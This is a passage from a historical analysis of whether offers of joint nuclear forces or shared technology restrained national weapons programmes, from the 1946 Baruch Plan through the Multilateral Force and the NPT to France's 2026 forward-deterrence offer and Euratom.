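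Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. On 30 December the Commission approved a report containing his proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), lists Gromyko's objections that day. He said that the report did not place the control system under the Security Council, that its terms on the veto amounted to a revision of the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. The vote did not put the plan into effect, because it still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

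### Did the offer slow the Soviet bomb?

The Baruch Plan meets the first test because the Soviet Union, unlike West Germany in the 1960s, already had a programme to restrain. Stalin had launched a crash programme in August 1945, within two weeks of Hiroshima and ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that both countries' atomic programmes continued unhindered during the talks on the Baruch Plan. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December, five days before the Commission voted. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949 and surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

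Records of Soviet decisions contain no evidence that the talks restrained the bomb project either. Stalin and Molotov's cables are about the wording of resolutions and how to answer American criticism. Holloway infers from them that both men followed the talks carefully, but this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its atomic monopoly, so it made sense to criticise the plan and offer a coherent alternative. Skobel'tsyn addressed his October letter to Lavrentii Beria, who ran the bomb project, and one other man. Beria would have been well placed to know if the talks had given Soviet leaders a reason to slow the work.

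Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up the American one. Gromyko was an interested witness recalling events long afterwards, but his account agrees with the cables. The diplomatic files alone would not prove that the offer had no effect on the laboratories. However, Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Russia has also declassified a great deal about the programme itself. No order to delay it has come to light. The fourth test does not apply, because the programme never paused and so could not revive.

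The offer may have carried a small risk of helping the Soviet programme. Soviet negotiators hoped to learn about the American programme, and the first round of disclosures was meant to be useful. The US government had already published the Smyth Report, a book about the wartime project, which proved so valuable that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

### Did Washington mean the plan to be accepted?

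The consultants were almost certainly sincere about the plan. They wrote that they had begun with little hope but came to believe a workable plan was possible, and Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that they meant it. The dispute is about whether Baruch and Truman were sincere.

The historian Shane Maddock takes the harshest view, that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Gregg Herken, whose history Zaidi and Dafoe rely on most, gives more weight to vanity. In his account, Baruch wrote his own terms because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. A third reading is that Baruch offered what he thought was the most the United States could safely concede, and was content to keep the monopoly if Moscow refused. The most favourable view appears in a foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study *The Baruch Plan*, which calls the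 plan "an early, serious attempt" at control.

American officials' commitment to the offer changed during 1946, which explains much of the disagreement about whether they meant it. Truman was interested enough early in the year to have a proposal drawn up, but lost interest by the middle of the year as he became convinced that concessions would not moderate Soviet policy. After that, the administration negotiated mainly so that Moscow would take the blame for failure. In his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman called the ten-to-nothing vote a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal, although a vote without Soviet support could do little to stop the Soviet bomb.

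American officials also underestimated the value of Soviet restraint. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and an official who expected such a long monopoly had little reason to offer much to prevent a Soviet bomb. Groves based his estimate on a belief that Washington and its allies could corner the world's uranium, but he kept this reasoning secret, so others could not check it. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The researcher Carl Shulman has calculated that Soviet national output in 1946 was roughly 14 times the cost of the American project, so the Soviet Union could afford a project of its own.

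A more sincere offer would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been equal in both atomic and conventional arms. Advocates of an international authority for AI still invoke the plan, but *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly treat its failure as a warning. Stalin was already committed to a bomb and feared inspection, so his refusal is little evidence of how a more hesitant rival would respond to an offer.

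### Britain loses its place

Britain's case is roughly the reverse, because it had a share in a joint programme and lost it. If joint access restrains national programmes, a country that loses access should start its own programme, then slow it if access returns.

Britain was the first country to begin a concerted bomb programme. Under the pressure of war it put the programme aside and sent its experts to the American project as junior partners. At Quebec in August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. A year later, at Hyde Park, New York, they agreed that full collaboration should continue after the war. The joint project had absorbed Britain's national programme, although wartime shortages had already made it hard for Britain to carry on alone.

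Congress then ended the arrangement with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, which banned sharing atomic weapons information with any foreign country. Few members of Congress knew about the secret wartime agreements the act overrode. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers under Prime Minister Clement Attlee secretly decided to develop an atomic bomb. Britain tested one in October 1952.

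The work had started before the Act, although the sequence suggests that the Act caused the decision. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Hiroshima led Britain to restart its project in 1945. That December ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium, a month after Truman had signed a paper promising Attlee full and effective cooperation. The British were therefore preparing to make the material for a bomb while they still expected American help. In April 1946, also before the Act, Truman refused to help Britain build its plants.

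British ministers also had motives that continued access might not have satisfied. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, told the January meeting that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. He thought other countries might well develop atomic weapons, and that Britain had to do so too unless an effective international system could prohibit them. The UN Commission had held its vote nine days earlier, and by then few people expected such a system. In an earlier argument over the cost of an enrichment plant, Bevin had said he did not want any future foreign secretary to be spoken to as the American secretary of state had just spoken to him. Britain also had no formal American guarantee of its defence until NATO was founded in 1949.

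The loss of access probably affected the form of the British programme more than the decision to have one. It made the bomb take longer and cost more, and it removed the argument that Britain could rely on a partnership instead. But the British mainly wanted knowledge from the partnership, and they could have used it to build a bomb sooner. A share in the weapons would have been a better substitute for a national programme. In 1949 the two governments did discuss a combined programme, in which Britain would have received some American-made bombs and scaled back its own production. The talks collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from the wartime project to Moscow, in February 1950. It is impossible to know whether Britain would have kept to such a bargain.

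Cooperation resumed in 1958, when Congress amended the Act to let the United States share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own. The two countries signed a defence agreement that July. Britain qualified because it had built atomic bombs and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The amendment thus rewarded Britain for advancing its national programme, the perverse incentive that bargaining theory predicts. Britain kept its nuclear weapons after access was restored, but it saved money and did less on its own by basing warheads on American designs and soon relying on American missiles to carry them.

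### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He hoped it would produce weapons, some of them based in space, that could destroy ballistic missiles in flight. Soviet leaders feared that a shield would make an American first strike possible, because the shield would only have to stop the few Soviet missiles that survived the strike. Reagan replied that the United States could share the shield. He raised the idea within days of announcing the programme, repeated it in his 1984 election campaign, and put it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in 1985.

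Reagan made a more specific offer in a letter to Gorbachev in July 1986. For five years, both countries would limit themselves to the research and testing allowed by the 1972 treaty on missile defences. After that, a country that wanted to deploy a defence would have to propose a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks on the plan produced no agreement, either country could deploy on six months' notice. Reagan was promising to negotiate about sharing, and the Soviet Union could not have stopped deployment if the talks failed.

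The two leaders met in Reykjavik that October and came close to agreeing to abolish their ballistic missiles, and perhaps all their nuclear weapons, within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that SDI testing stay in the laboratory for those ten years. Reagan refused and again offered to share the results. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously, since the United States would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. The summit ended without an agreement.

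Reagan appears to have been sincere, and told Gorbachev that he would give up the programme if he thought it could not be shared. But his sincerity did little to make the offer credible, because he would leave office in January 1989, many years before anyone could deploy such a shield, and a later president or Congress would decide whether to share it. Roosevelt's promise to Churchill had lasted less than a year after the war, even though Britain was an ally.

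Reagan's successors would also have had good reasons to break the promise. Soviet engineers could have studied a shared shield for weaknesses, so sharing might have made the American one less effective. The Soviet Union would have depended on the United States for repairs and improvements. The better the technology worked, the more the United States would have gained by keeping it to itself, so the temptation to withdraw the offer would have been strongest when the time came to share. By then, Gorbachev would have had to reduce his missile force, weakening his ability to make Washington keep its word.

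Reagan's offer to share missile defences does not appear to have restrained any Soviet programme. Soviet planners worked on cheaper ways to get missiles past a shield. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed one that December without any arrangement for sharing defences. The treaty required both sides to destroy missiles they already had, under inspection, so neither had to rely on a promise to share technology later.

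Sharing some of the technology from the start, as in Stafford and Trager's model, might have made the American promise to share missile defences easier to believe. But American export controls ruled that out in 1986, because they barred the Soviet Union from buying even far less sensitive equipment.

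## Joint forces offered to allies: the European Defence Community and the Multilateral Force

Allies have less to fear from each other than rivals do, and a sponsor that already keeps troops in its ally's country can make more believable promises. West Germany's allies made it two large offers of joint forces. In 1950 France proposed a European army, hoping to avoid a German one. From 1960 the United States proposed a jointly owned fleet of nuclear missiles, partly to keep the West Germans from wanting a bomb of their own. Neither force was ever created, and West Germany soon had its own army, but it never built a nuclear weapon.

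### A European army in place of a German one

West Germany had no armed forces in 1950, and American, British and French troops still occupied it. After North Korea invaded South Korea that June, American officials feared a similar attack in Europe, and in September they told their allies they wanted German divisions in NATO. The French government depended on American military aid and could not easily refuse, but few members of the French parliament would have voted for a German army so soon after the war.

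On 24 October the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army under a European defence minister. German soldiers would serve in it alongside other nationalities, in the smallest possible units. France and the other members could keep some national forces outside it, but West Germany would have no army, general staff or defence ministry of its own.

The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, accepted the idea and was able to bargain over the terms because Washington wanted German soldiers. On 27 May 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create the European Defence Community (EDC). The treaty treated the Germans much more equally than Pleven's plan had. Each basic unit of about 13,000 men would come from a single country, and nationalities would mix only at higher levels. The occupying powers also agreed to end the occupation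 when the treaty took effect, so Adenauer had a strong reason to ratify it whatever he thought of a European army.

According to *Stuck Onshore* (2024), successive American administrations wanted to build up France and West Germany so that American troops could leave Europe. That prospect probably did not reassure the French. Britain was staying out of the EDC, and the French army would have lost part of its independence to a body in which the Germans might one day be the strongest member. Stalin's death and the Korean armistice in 1953 also made a Soviet attack seem less likely. That December the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, threatened an "agonizing reappraisal" of American commitments if the EDC failed. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly nevertheless voted by 319 to 264 to drop the treaty without a full debate.

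The allies agreed on a replacement within two months, at conferences in London and Paris. West Germany would join NATO and the Western European Union, an enlarged version of an existing alliance between Britain, France and the Benelux countries. West Germany could have about as many soldiers as the EDC would have allowed, roughly half a million in twelve divisions, but they would serve under NATO command. A new agency would check its arms stocks. Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, using definitions taken largely from the EDC treaty. Britain agreed to keep four divisions and an air force on the continent (Lanoszka 2018, *Atomic Assurance*). French critics of the EDC had wanted that kind of commitment.

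West Germany joined NATO in May 1955 and appointed its first volunteers in November, more than five years after the American request but less than fifteen months after the EDC's defeat. It could not have raised an army during those years even without the offer, although the timing appears to meet the fourth test of restraint, that a programme revives once an offer lapses. The country was under occupation, and Washington was unwilling to override France. Many West Germans opposed rearmament, and the Social Democrats fought it in the constitutional court. Meanwhile, the office planning the future army started work within days of Pleven's speech and continued throughout the talks.

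The offer of a European Defence Community slowed German rearmament mainly by giving French governments a respectable way to withhold consent. It is hard to say how much of the delay the offer caused, because France might simply have refused without it. The lasting limits on German forces came from the 1954 settlement, which combined inspection, NATO command and a continuing allied presence.

### A bomb shared with France and Italy

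Adenauer had promised only that West Germany would not make nuclear weapons on its own territory. The promise did not rule out making them in another country or owning part of a joint force. He later told President Kennedy that the promise was valid only while circumstances remained unchanged, and that Dulles had agreed. An American study in 1962 could not confirm that Dulles had agreed.

In July 1956 the New York Times reported that the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to cut the army by a third. Adenauer wrote to Dulles that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. In October he moved Franz Josef Strauss from the ministry of atomic affairs to the ministry of defence. By December 1957, according to Lanoszka, West Germany had quietly begun a project with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons. American officials knew the three governments were working together,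 but not how far the work involved weapons. Charles de Gaulle ended the project in June 1958, soon after he returned to power in France.

France, Italy and West Germany were planning a joint development body, which attracted West Germany because it could get round a limit on national production. A joint body can therefore help a state move towards a weapon as well as restrain it. The project also shows that German interest in nuclear weapons was real and not just an American fear, although American diplomats found almost no support for a national force by 1965. Washington did not offer the Multilateral Force (MLF) until December 1960, after the project had ended, so that offer cannot have been the cause.

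Lanoszka finds no second West German attempt at a weapons programme. He describes the country's policy after 1958 as hedging, in which the government resisted early drafts of a non-proliferation treaty, supported nuclear sharing in NATO and built up a civil nuclear industry.

### Many crews and an American veto

The first version of the MLF consisted of five American submarines with 80 Polaris missiles, which Washington would commit to NATO if the Europeans could agree on how to manage them. *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov, 2004) describes its purpose as political, since the United States would still have held 95 per cent of NATO's nuclear weapons. According to *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017), the MLF was meant to give West Germany more say in decisions on using nuclear weapons and to close off its option of an independent force.

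From January 1963, Kustnetsov writes, Washington also wanted the MLF to draw West Germany away from a military union with France. Kennedy had just promised Polaris missiles to Britain, on condition that they became part of a NATO force, and had offered them to France on similar terms. De Gaulle refused and suggested instead that the Germans take part in the French nuclear strike force, which they would support with conventional troops. The MLF was now competing with the French offer as well as with a possible national programme.

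In February Kennedy replaced the submarines with surface ships, about 25 in the later plan. Each ship would have a crew of several nationalities, so that no government could sail away with its missiles. A committee could fire them only by unanimous vote, which gave the United States and every other member a veto. German negotiators worried that a small ally might block the use of the weapons when Germany needed them. Adenauer nevertheless accepted the surface ships and the American veto that April. Kennedy privately doubted that German enthusiasm would last long once the Germans saw "how little they were getting for their money", according to a record that Lanoszka quotes.

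From the summer of 1964 until December 1965, the navies tested a mixed crew on an American destroyer, the USS Biddle. About half the crew came from Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Greece and Turkey. Kustnetsov reports that the sailors cooperated well. But the trial could not settle the allies' main disagreements, which were about who would pay and who could fire the missiles.

Ludwig Erhard, who succeeded Adenauer in October 1963, wanted the force more than any other European leader because he valued ties with Washington more than ties with Paris. Strauss, by then out of office, opposed it because he valued ties with Paris more. In autumn 1964 Erhard said, first privately and then publicly, that the United States and West Germany might go ahead by themselves if the other allies would not agree. President Johnson warned him not to pursue the idea.

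British ministers regarded the MLF as a costly answer to a German threat that they did not believe in, and argued that a small share in nuclear weapons was more likely to make Germany want more than to satisfy it. But they feared being left out, so they proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead. Britain would contribute its bombers and Polaris submarines, the United States would add at least as many submarines, and the non-nuclear allies would share in a smaller mixed-crew fleet. Discussion of this proposal took more than a year. Neither fleet was built, and Strauss blamed the British proposal for the MLF's failure.

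The Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, approved of the MLF in principle but would not commit himself before an election, and Italian politicians later became less willing to endorse it. The Dutch government never decided whether to join. The Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing* describes cabinet minutes in which Dutch ministers had the same argument as the British. The defence minister said in 1963 that the allies should bring Germany in to keep it from following the French example. Another minister objected that this would simply give the Germans access to nuclear weapons.

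A later Dutch foreign ministry paper listed six advantages of the Multilateral Force, all of them political, such as tying the United States to Europe. It mentioned a possible German bomb only briefly. The next defence minister, Piet de Jong, called the force "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable", since the West already had more nuclear weapons than it could use. He wanted to spend the money on conventional arms. Dutch ministers joined the talks anyway and agreed to send 20 to 25 men to the trial ship.

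De Gaulle would not join the MLF, but at first he did not mind if the Germans did, and he thought it might keep them from developing their own force. He changed his mind in late October 1964, when agreement on the MLF looked close. French ministers then told Bonn that German membership would end cooperation under the two countries' 1963 treaty of friendship. They also threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market. Erhard was already in a dispute with Paris over grain prices, and the two disputes became hard to separate.

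### Johnson stops pressing

On 17 December 1964 Johnson signed a memorandum stating that the United States would not press its allies for a binding agreement on the MLF. He leaked it to the press so that enthusiasts in the State Department would have to comply. The French threats had alarmed him, the British were reluctant, and only West Germany was eager. Congress never had to reject the plan, and no government had to withdraw from it.

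The MLF remained on the agenda for more than a year after that. According to Kustnetsov, Johnson's officials thought that continuing the talks would help Erhard resist de Gaulle's supporters in the German government. Alberque reports that some of the same State Department enthusiasts also kept lobbying the allies against Johnson's wishes, and that Johnson learned of this only later. The reserve offer was therefore partly a policy and partly the work of officials who would not give up on the MLF. This can't have made it easier for the West Germans to judge how likely the force was to be created.

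In the meantime, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara offered the allies another option. At a meeting in Paris that began on 31 May 1965, he proposed a committee of defence ministers to consult on nuclear weapons. It first met in November and had three working groups. The members of the nuclear planning group were the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Turkey. In February 1966 they discussed the Soviet threat, NATO's available forces and the likely results of a nuclear war. American officials agreed to continue this work "without prejudice to the hardware solution", meaning a jointly owned force, so that the West Germans did not yet have to choose between consultation and such a force.

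In December 1966 NATO ministers created a permanent Nuclear Planning Group. Its members could see information about nuclear weapons and discuss how to use them, but the group owned no weapons and could not decide to fire any. Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, had predicted that such a committee might satisfy the West German government, but it did not fully do so. According to the State Department, German ministers kept asking for a say before anyone used nuclear weapons, and in March 1968 Johnson approved further arrangements for consulting them.

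### How the offer held up the treaty

In April 1963 American diplomats gave the Soviet government a three-article draft non-proliferation treaty. An accompanying document preserved NATO's right to create a multilateral force. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, replied that any such force would be a first step towards proliferation. He expected its members to replace unanimity with majority voting later, which would remove the American veto. His fear was reasonable, because outsiders cannot enforce a sponsor's promise that a joint body will keep its original rules.

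The Soviet position was more flexible in 1963. That October Nikita Khrushchev told his allies that he would accept NATO's nuclear arrangements if a treaty kept the West Germans from acquiring weapons. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, protested strongly and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces by name. A few weeks later Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, said that Moscow would sign a treaty if Washington dropped the MLF. Khrushchev lost power a year later, and his successors took a harder line. In December 1964 Gromyko told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that the Soviet Union would regard an MLF in any form as a hostile act.

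American and Soviet negotiators agreed on the treaty's wording about nuclear sharing in New York in September 1966. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever", and Article II bars other states from receiving them. This ruled out a jointly owned fleet but not NATO's existing arrangements, because American bombs in Europe stay under American control until a president releases them in a war. Alberque concludes that the two governments chose the wording specifically to allow these arrangements. The Soviet Union gave up its attempt to weaken them and got a guarantee that the West Germans would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime.

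The MLF may have delayed the treaty by as much as three years, from Gromyko's offer in late 1963 to the meetings in New York. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the force as anathema to Soviet leaders, who feared any step that brought West Germany closer to a bomb. But the MLF probably did not cause the whole delay. The new Soviet leaders also had to satisfy Poland and East Germany, and Moscow protested even against McNamara's committee, which would own no weapons. American officials could not tell whether Soviet negotiators really feared these arrangements or were trying to divide NATO.

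Keeping the offer open also made it harder to withdraw. Kurt Kiesinger, who became chancellor in December 1966, complained that Washington had not told the Germans enough about the treaty's new Article I. According to an American memorandum from early 1967 in the National Security Archive, Washington was "victimized by our previous record" of firm support for German interests. The West Germans then won other concessions. Inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would help carry out the treaty's checks, and the treaty would at first last 25 years instead of indefinitely. Washington also accepted that a future European federation could have a nuclear force if the federation included Britain or France.

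### Why West Germany did not build a bomb

The evidence that the MLF itself restrained West Germany is thin. The project with France and Italy had ended thirty months before the United States proposed the force. In 1961 Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister that Adenauer and Strauss had both told him a multilateral arrangement could meet their needs. This supports the case for the offer, but it is a sponsor's report of what two men said while they were seeking a share in nuclear weapons. German ministers also used American fears of a German bomb to argue for the MLF, telling Washington that the force would strengthen moderates at home. Bargaining theory would predict this, because the United States had made those fears clear.

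Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, thinks that Johnson's decision to abandon the MLF weakened American assurances and revived Bonn's interest in nuclear weapons. If that interest did revive when the offer lapsed, the offer had probably been restraining it. But Lanoszka finds no new weapons project in these years, and Hughes saw no move towards one in 1966. The revival seems to have consisted of resistance to the treaty, which a government might show just to get better terms.

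In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy argues that protection alone may not be enough to stop an ally from building a bomb. An ally in danger can never be sure that its protector will stay, so the protector may also have to threaten to leave. Gerzhoy's main evidence for the last stage of the West German case is a conversation in February 1968. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, a leading member of Kiesinger's party, that if West Germany refused the treaty and built its own weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed in the difficult period that followed.

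Lanoszka doubts that this threat was decisive. West German leaders had already chosen not to build a national force, and Barzel's summary of the meeting for Kiesinger did not mention the threat. Kiesinger never signed the treaty. Lanoszka also shows that American pressure often achieved little. McNamara told Bonn that American troops could not stay unless West Germany bought enough American equipment to cover what they cost the United States in foreign exchange. In the first year of a 1964 agreement, Bonn paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion due under it. The threat to withdraw troops was weak because carrying it out would have hurt the United States too, and might have made the Germans want a bomb more.

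West Germany signed the treaty because its government changed. *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?* (Payne 2026) describes a long quarrel in which Strauss opposed the treaty and Willy Brandt, the Social Democratic foreign minister, supported it. The election of September 1969 made Brandt chancellor, and he signed in November. He wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and Soviet leaders would not take his policy seriously without a signature. An American document from the time attributes the progress to an "absence of pressure" from Washington.

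Pressure did matter, though less directly. Egon Bahr, Brandt's closest adviser, wrote in 1968 that West Germany could not risk holding out against all its allies, especially its protector. Kiesinger admitted in 1969 that a country in West Germany's position would eventually have to sign the treaty. These statements come from the target state's own leaders, so they are better evidence than Rostow's threat or Ball's warnings about a nationalist Germany. However, they concern only the signing. Gerzhoy and Lanoszka are partly arguing about why Bonn made a formal promise in 1969, which is a different question from why it had not built a weapon in the preceding eleven years.

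Lanoszka explains West Germany's nuclear decisions mainly by the presence of American troops. When Adenauer thought in 1956 that the troops might leave, he turned to France and Italy and lost confidence in nuclear guarantees that were not backed by soldiers. Lanoszka suggests that West Germany might have had a full weapons programme without NATO. Miller objects to theories of this kind because West Germany was interested in nuclear weapons even though it had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever given an ally, including hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Some later threats of withdrawal also did not have the effect of the 1956 one. Kennedy considered cuts in 1963, and an agreement in 1967 allowed 35,000 Americans to go home, but West Germany started no new nuclear project.

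By the 1960s, though, a German bomb had become much less attractive. De Gaulle had ruled out getting one through France, and a purely national programme would have broken the 1954 promise and alarmed every neighbour. American protection made the risk unnecessary. The Nuclear Planning Group probably helped ministers accept a permanently lower status than Britain and France, but they were still worried. At a meeting of the West German defence council in January 1968, a year after the group began work, the atmosphere was "heavy and despondent", and Kiesinger called the inflexible treaty drafts a danger to German security.

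None of these measures limited West Germany's ability to build a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive cites an American estimate from 1966 that the country could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years. By the mid-1970s, West Germany could both enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and it was selling sensitive technology to Brazil.

### Did Italy turn to its own missile?

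Writers on Italian nuclear policy sometimes present Alfa, an Italian ballistic missile of the 1970s, as Italy's response to the failure of the MLF. If that were right, it would suggest that the MLF offer had been restraining a second country. Italy certainly wanted a share in seaborne missiles. By the early 1960s its navy had fitted the cruiser Giuseppe Garibaldi with launch tubes for Polaris missiles, which the United States never supplied.

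The dates do not fit the claim well. Italy began work on Alfa in about 1971, more than six years after Johnson stopped pressing for the MLF. By then it had joined the Nuclear Planning Group and, in January 1969, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Engineers tested the solid-fuel first stage in the mid-1970s, and the project ended around when Italy ratified the treaty in 1975. Alfa may well have been a hedge, since a missile with a range of about 1,600 kilometres would have made most sense with a nuclear warhead. But the MLF was not Italy's only loss. Among others, it had lost the American Jupiter missiles that it hosted until 1963. The order of events cannot show which of these losses, if any, mattered.

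### What France has offered its neighbours since 2025

European governments are again discussing shared nuclear protection, this time because they doubt that the United States will keep defending them against Russia. In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron opened a "strategic debate" on using French weapons to protect allies, a subject he had first raised in 2020 (Chevreuil, *European Deterrence at a Crossroads*, 2025). On 2 March 2026 he made a more definite offer, called "forward deterrence". Allies could take part in French nuclear exercises, and France could temporarily send aircraft from its nuclear force to their territory (OSW, *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe*, 2026). Macron also announced that France would build more warheads.

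France's offer would not create a joint force, because the partners would own no weapons and the French president alone would decide whether to fire. The offer resembles the one de Gaulle made to Bonn in 1963, with French weapons and German conventional support. It also resembles the Nuclear Planning Group, since it gives partners information and a chance to be heard. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, described it as "being at the table", in AFP's *Europe reacts to Macron's atomic offer* (2026). She ruled out French bombs on Danish soil.

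Germany has gone furthest in nuclear cooperation with France. The two countries set up a nuclear steering group in March. In July a French nuclear-capable Rafale visited a German air base for the first time, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz confirmed that German conventional forces would join a French nuclear exercise, according to Defense News' *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* (2026). This happened at the countries' first major high-level defence meeting since their joint fighter aircraft project collapsed, so nuclear consultation evidently survived the quarrel that ended the project.

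Ten countries have now joined in some form, and Italy has declined, according to the Hindustan Times' *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*. Macron has given none of them an explicit guarantee. He has said only that France's vital interests have a European dimension and has left their limits vague. That vagueness may make Russia more cautious, but it gives a worried ally less to rely on than a treaty or a permanent garrison would.

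The public case for the scheme is that it would help deter Russia. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces describes forward deterrence as a way to give substance to the European side of France's vital interests, and Macron has talked of complicating an enemy's calculations. In their joint declaration in March, France and Germany reaffirmed their duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Defense News' *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* (2026), but they did not say that the offer exists to prevent a German or Polish bomb. An analyst's commentary, Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), does list preventing proliferation among the aims. Any cabinet papers that could confirm this will probably stay closed for decades.

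Poland is the most useful country to watch because some of its leaders have talked openly about national weapons. A few days before Macron's speech, the president's chief security adviser, Sławomir Cenckiewicz, doubted that France was a credible partner and mentioned "sovereign nuclear capabilities" as a possible response to the Russian threat, according to The Straits Times' *Polish presidential aide questions France's role in any Europe nuclear plan*. Prime Minister Donald Tusk welcomed the French offer, but the day after the speech he also said that Poland would prepare for "the most autonomous actions possible" in nuclear security. Fox News' *Macron vows nuclear arsenal boost as Europe turns to nukes* took this as a sign that Poland would eventually seek a bomb. Tusk's words were vaguer than that, but they do not suggest that the offer had settled the question of national weapons.

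French and Polish officials held the first meeting of their own nuclear group in July, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Poland and France launch nuclear umbrella talks*. Poland has no known weapons programme yet for the talks to have stopped. If its leaders stopped discussing national weapons while American protection stayed the same, there would be a stronger case that the French offer had restrained them than there ever was for the MLF in West Germany. If American troops left at the same time, Polish leaders might well have a much stronger motive to seek a national bomb, making it harder for the French offer to restrain them.

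The scheme's future also depends on who governs France. Macron cannot stand in the 2027 presidential election, and a successor could end the visits and exercises without breaking a treaty. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the scheme needs foundations that can survive political change, and that its success also depends on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing. In September RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing* argued that Europeans still had little idea how they would respond together in a crisis or what to do next.

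## Joint technology programmes: Euratom, European rockets, satellites and enrichment

While American diplomats discussed a joint missile fleet with their allies, other officials in Washington looked for civil projects that would leave European engineers less time for weapons. In 1966 Vice President Hubert Humphrey called this "positive disarmament". He meant starting something, such as a space programme, so expensive that a medium-sized country could not afford missiles as well.

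The historian John Krige made the policy a central theme of his book *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe* (2016), which covers nuclear power, rockets and uranium centrifuges. Nuti, Rabinowitz and colleagues debate the book with him in *Roundtable 9-19* (2017). Krige thinks a sponsor should share some technology but withhold the most sensitive items. Sharing gives the sponsor influence and lets its scientists see what the other country is doing, while withholding still slows a weapons programme. American agencies often disagreed about which items were too sensitive to share.

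### Euratom and the French bomb

The first attempt was American support for the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). The six countries that had signed the failed defence treaty of 1952 began planning Euratom in 1955 and signed its treaty in March 1957. Krige (2016) calls European integration "an Instrument of Nuclear Non-Proliferation" in the subtitle of his chapter on these negotiations, *The United States and the Promotion of Euratom, 1955–56*.

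State Department officials feared that West Germany would build a bomb, and hoped a nuclear community would tie the country "organically to the West". At first they did not object to European nuclear weapons, provided the Europeans built them within an integrated framework. The main inducement was American enriched uranium for power reactors, which would also keep the Europeans dependent on the United States.

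The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled the American technology on offer, feared that Euratom would pass it on to the French. American law also did not recognise a supranational body as a partner for nuclear contracts. The offer was losing value too, because by the late 1950s other countries had learned much of what the United States had to teach.

The European governments wanted different things. Britain stayed out and saw itself as competing with the continent. West Germany disliked tight controls and wanted more say over its own fissile material, while France wanted to keep the option of a bomb. The Suez crisis of 1956 and the first Soviet satellites in 1957 revived interest in a joint programme, but Euratom emerged much weaker than its American supporters had imagined. Its inspectors had no authority over material that a member set aside for defence.

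Euratom does not appear to have restrained France. In October 1957, seven months after France signed the treaty on joint civil nuclear power, the US National Security Council was still telling the administration to persuade France not to produce nuclear weapons. De Gaulle sped up work on warheads and rockets when he returned to power in June 1958, and France tested a bomb in 1960. Euratom does not appear to have restrained West Germany or Italy either. Both had joined France in the secret weapons project by December 1957, so half of Euratom's members were working on a joint bomb within a year of signing the treaty. De Gaulle later ended the project.

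The historian Alex Wellerstein, one of the reviewers in Nuti and colleagues, concludes that too few governments wanted Euratom for it to succeed. That may be too harsh on the organisation, which still exists and inspects civil nuclear material. But the judgement does apply to the American hope that civil work would displace military work, because a country as rich as France could pay for both if it wanted to.

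### A rocket that was almost a missile

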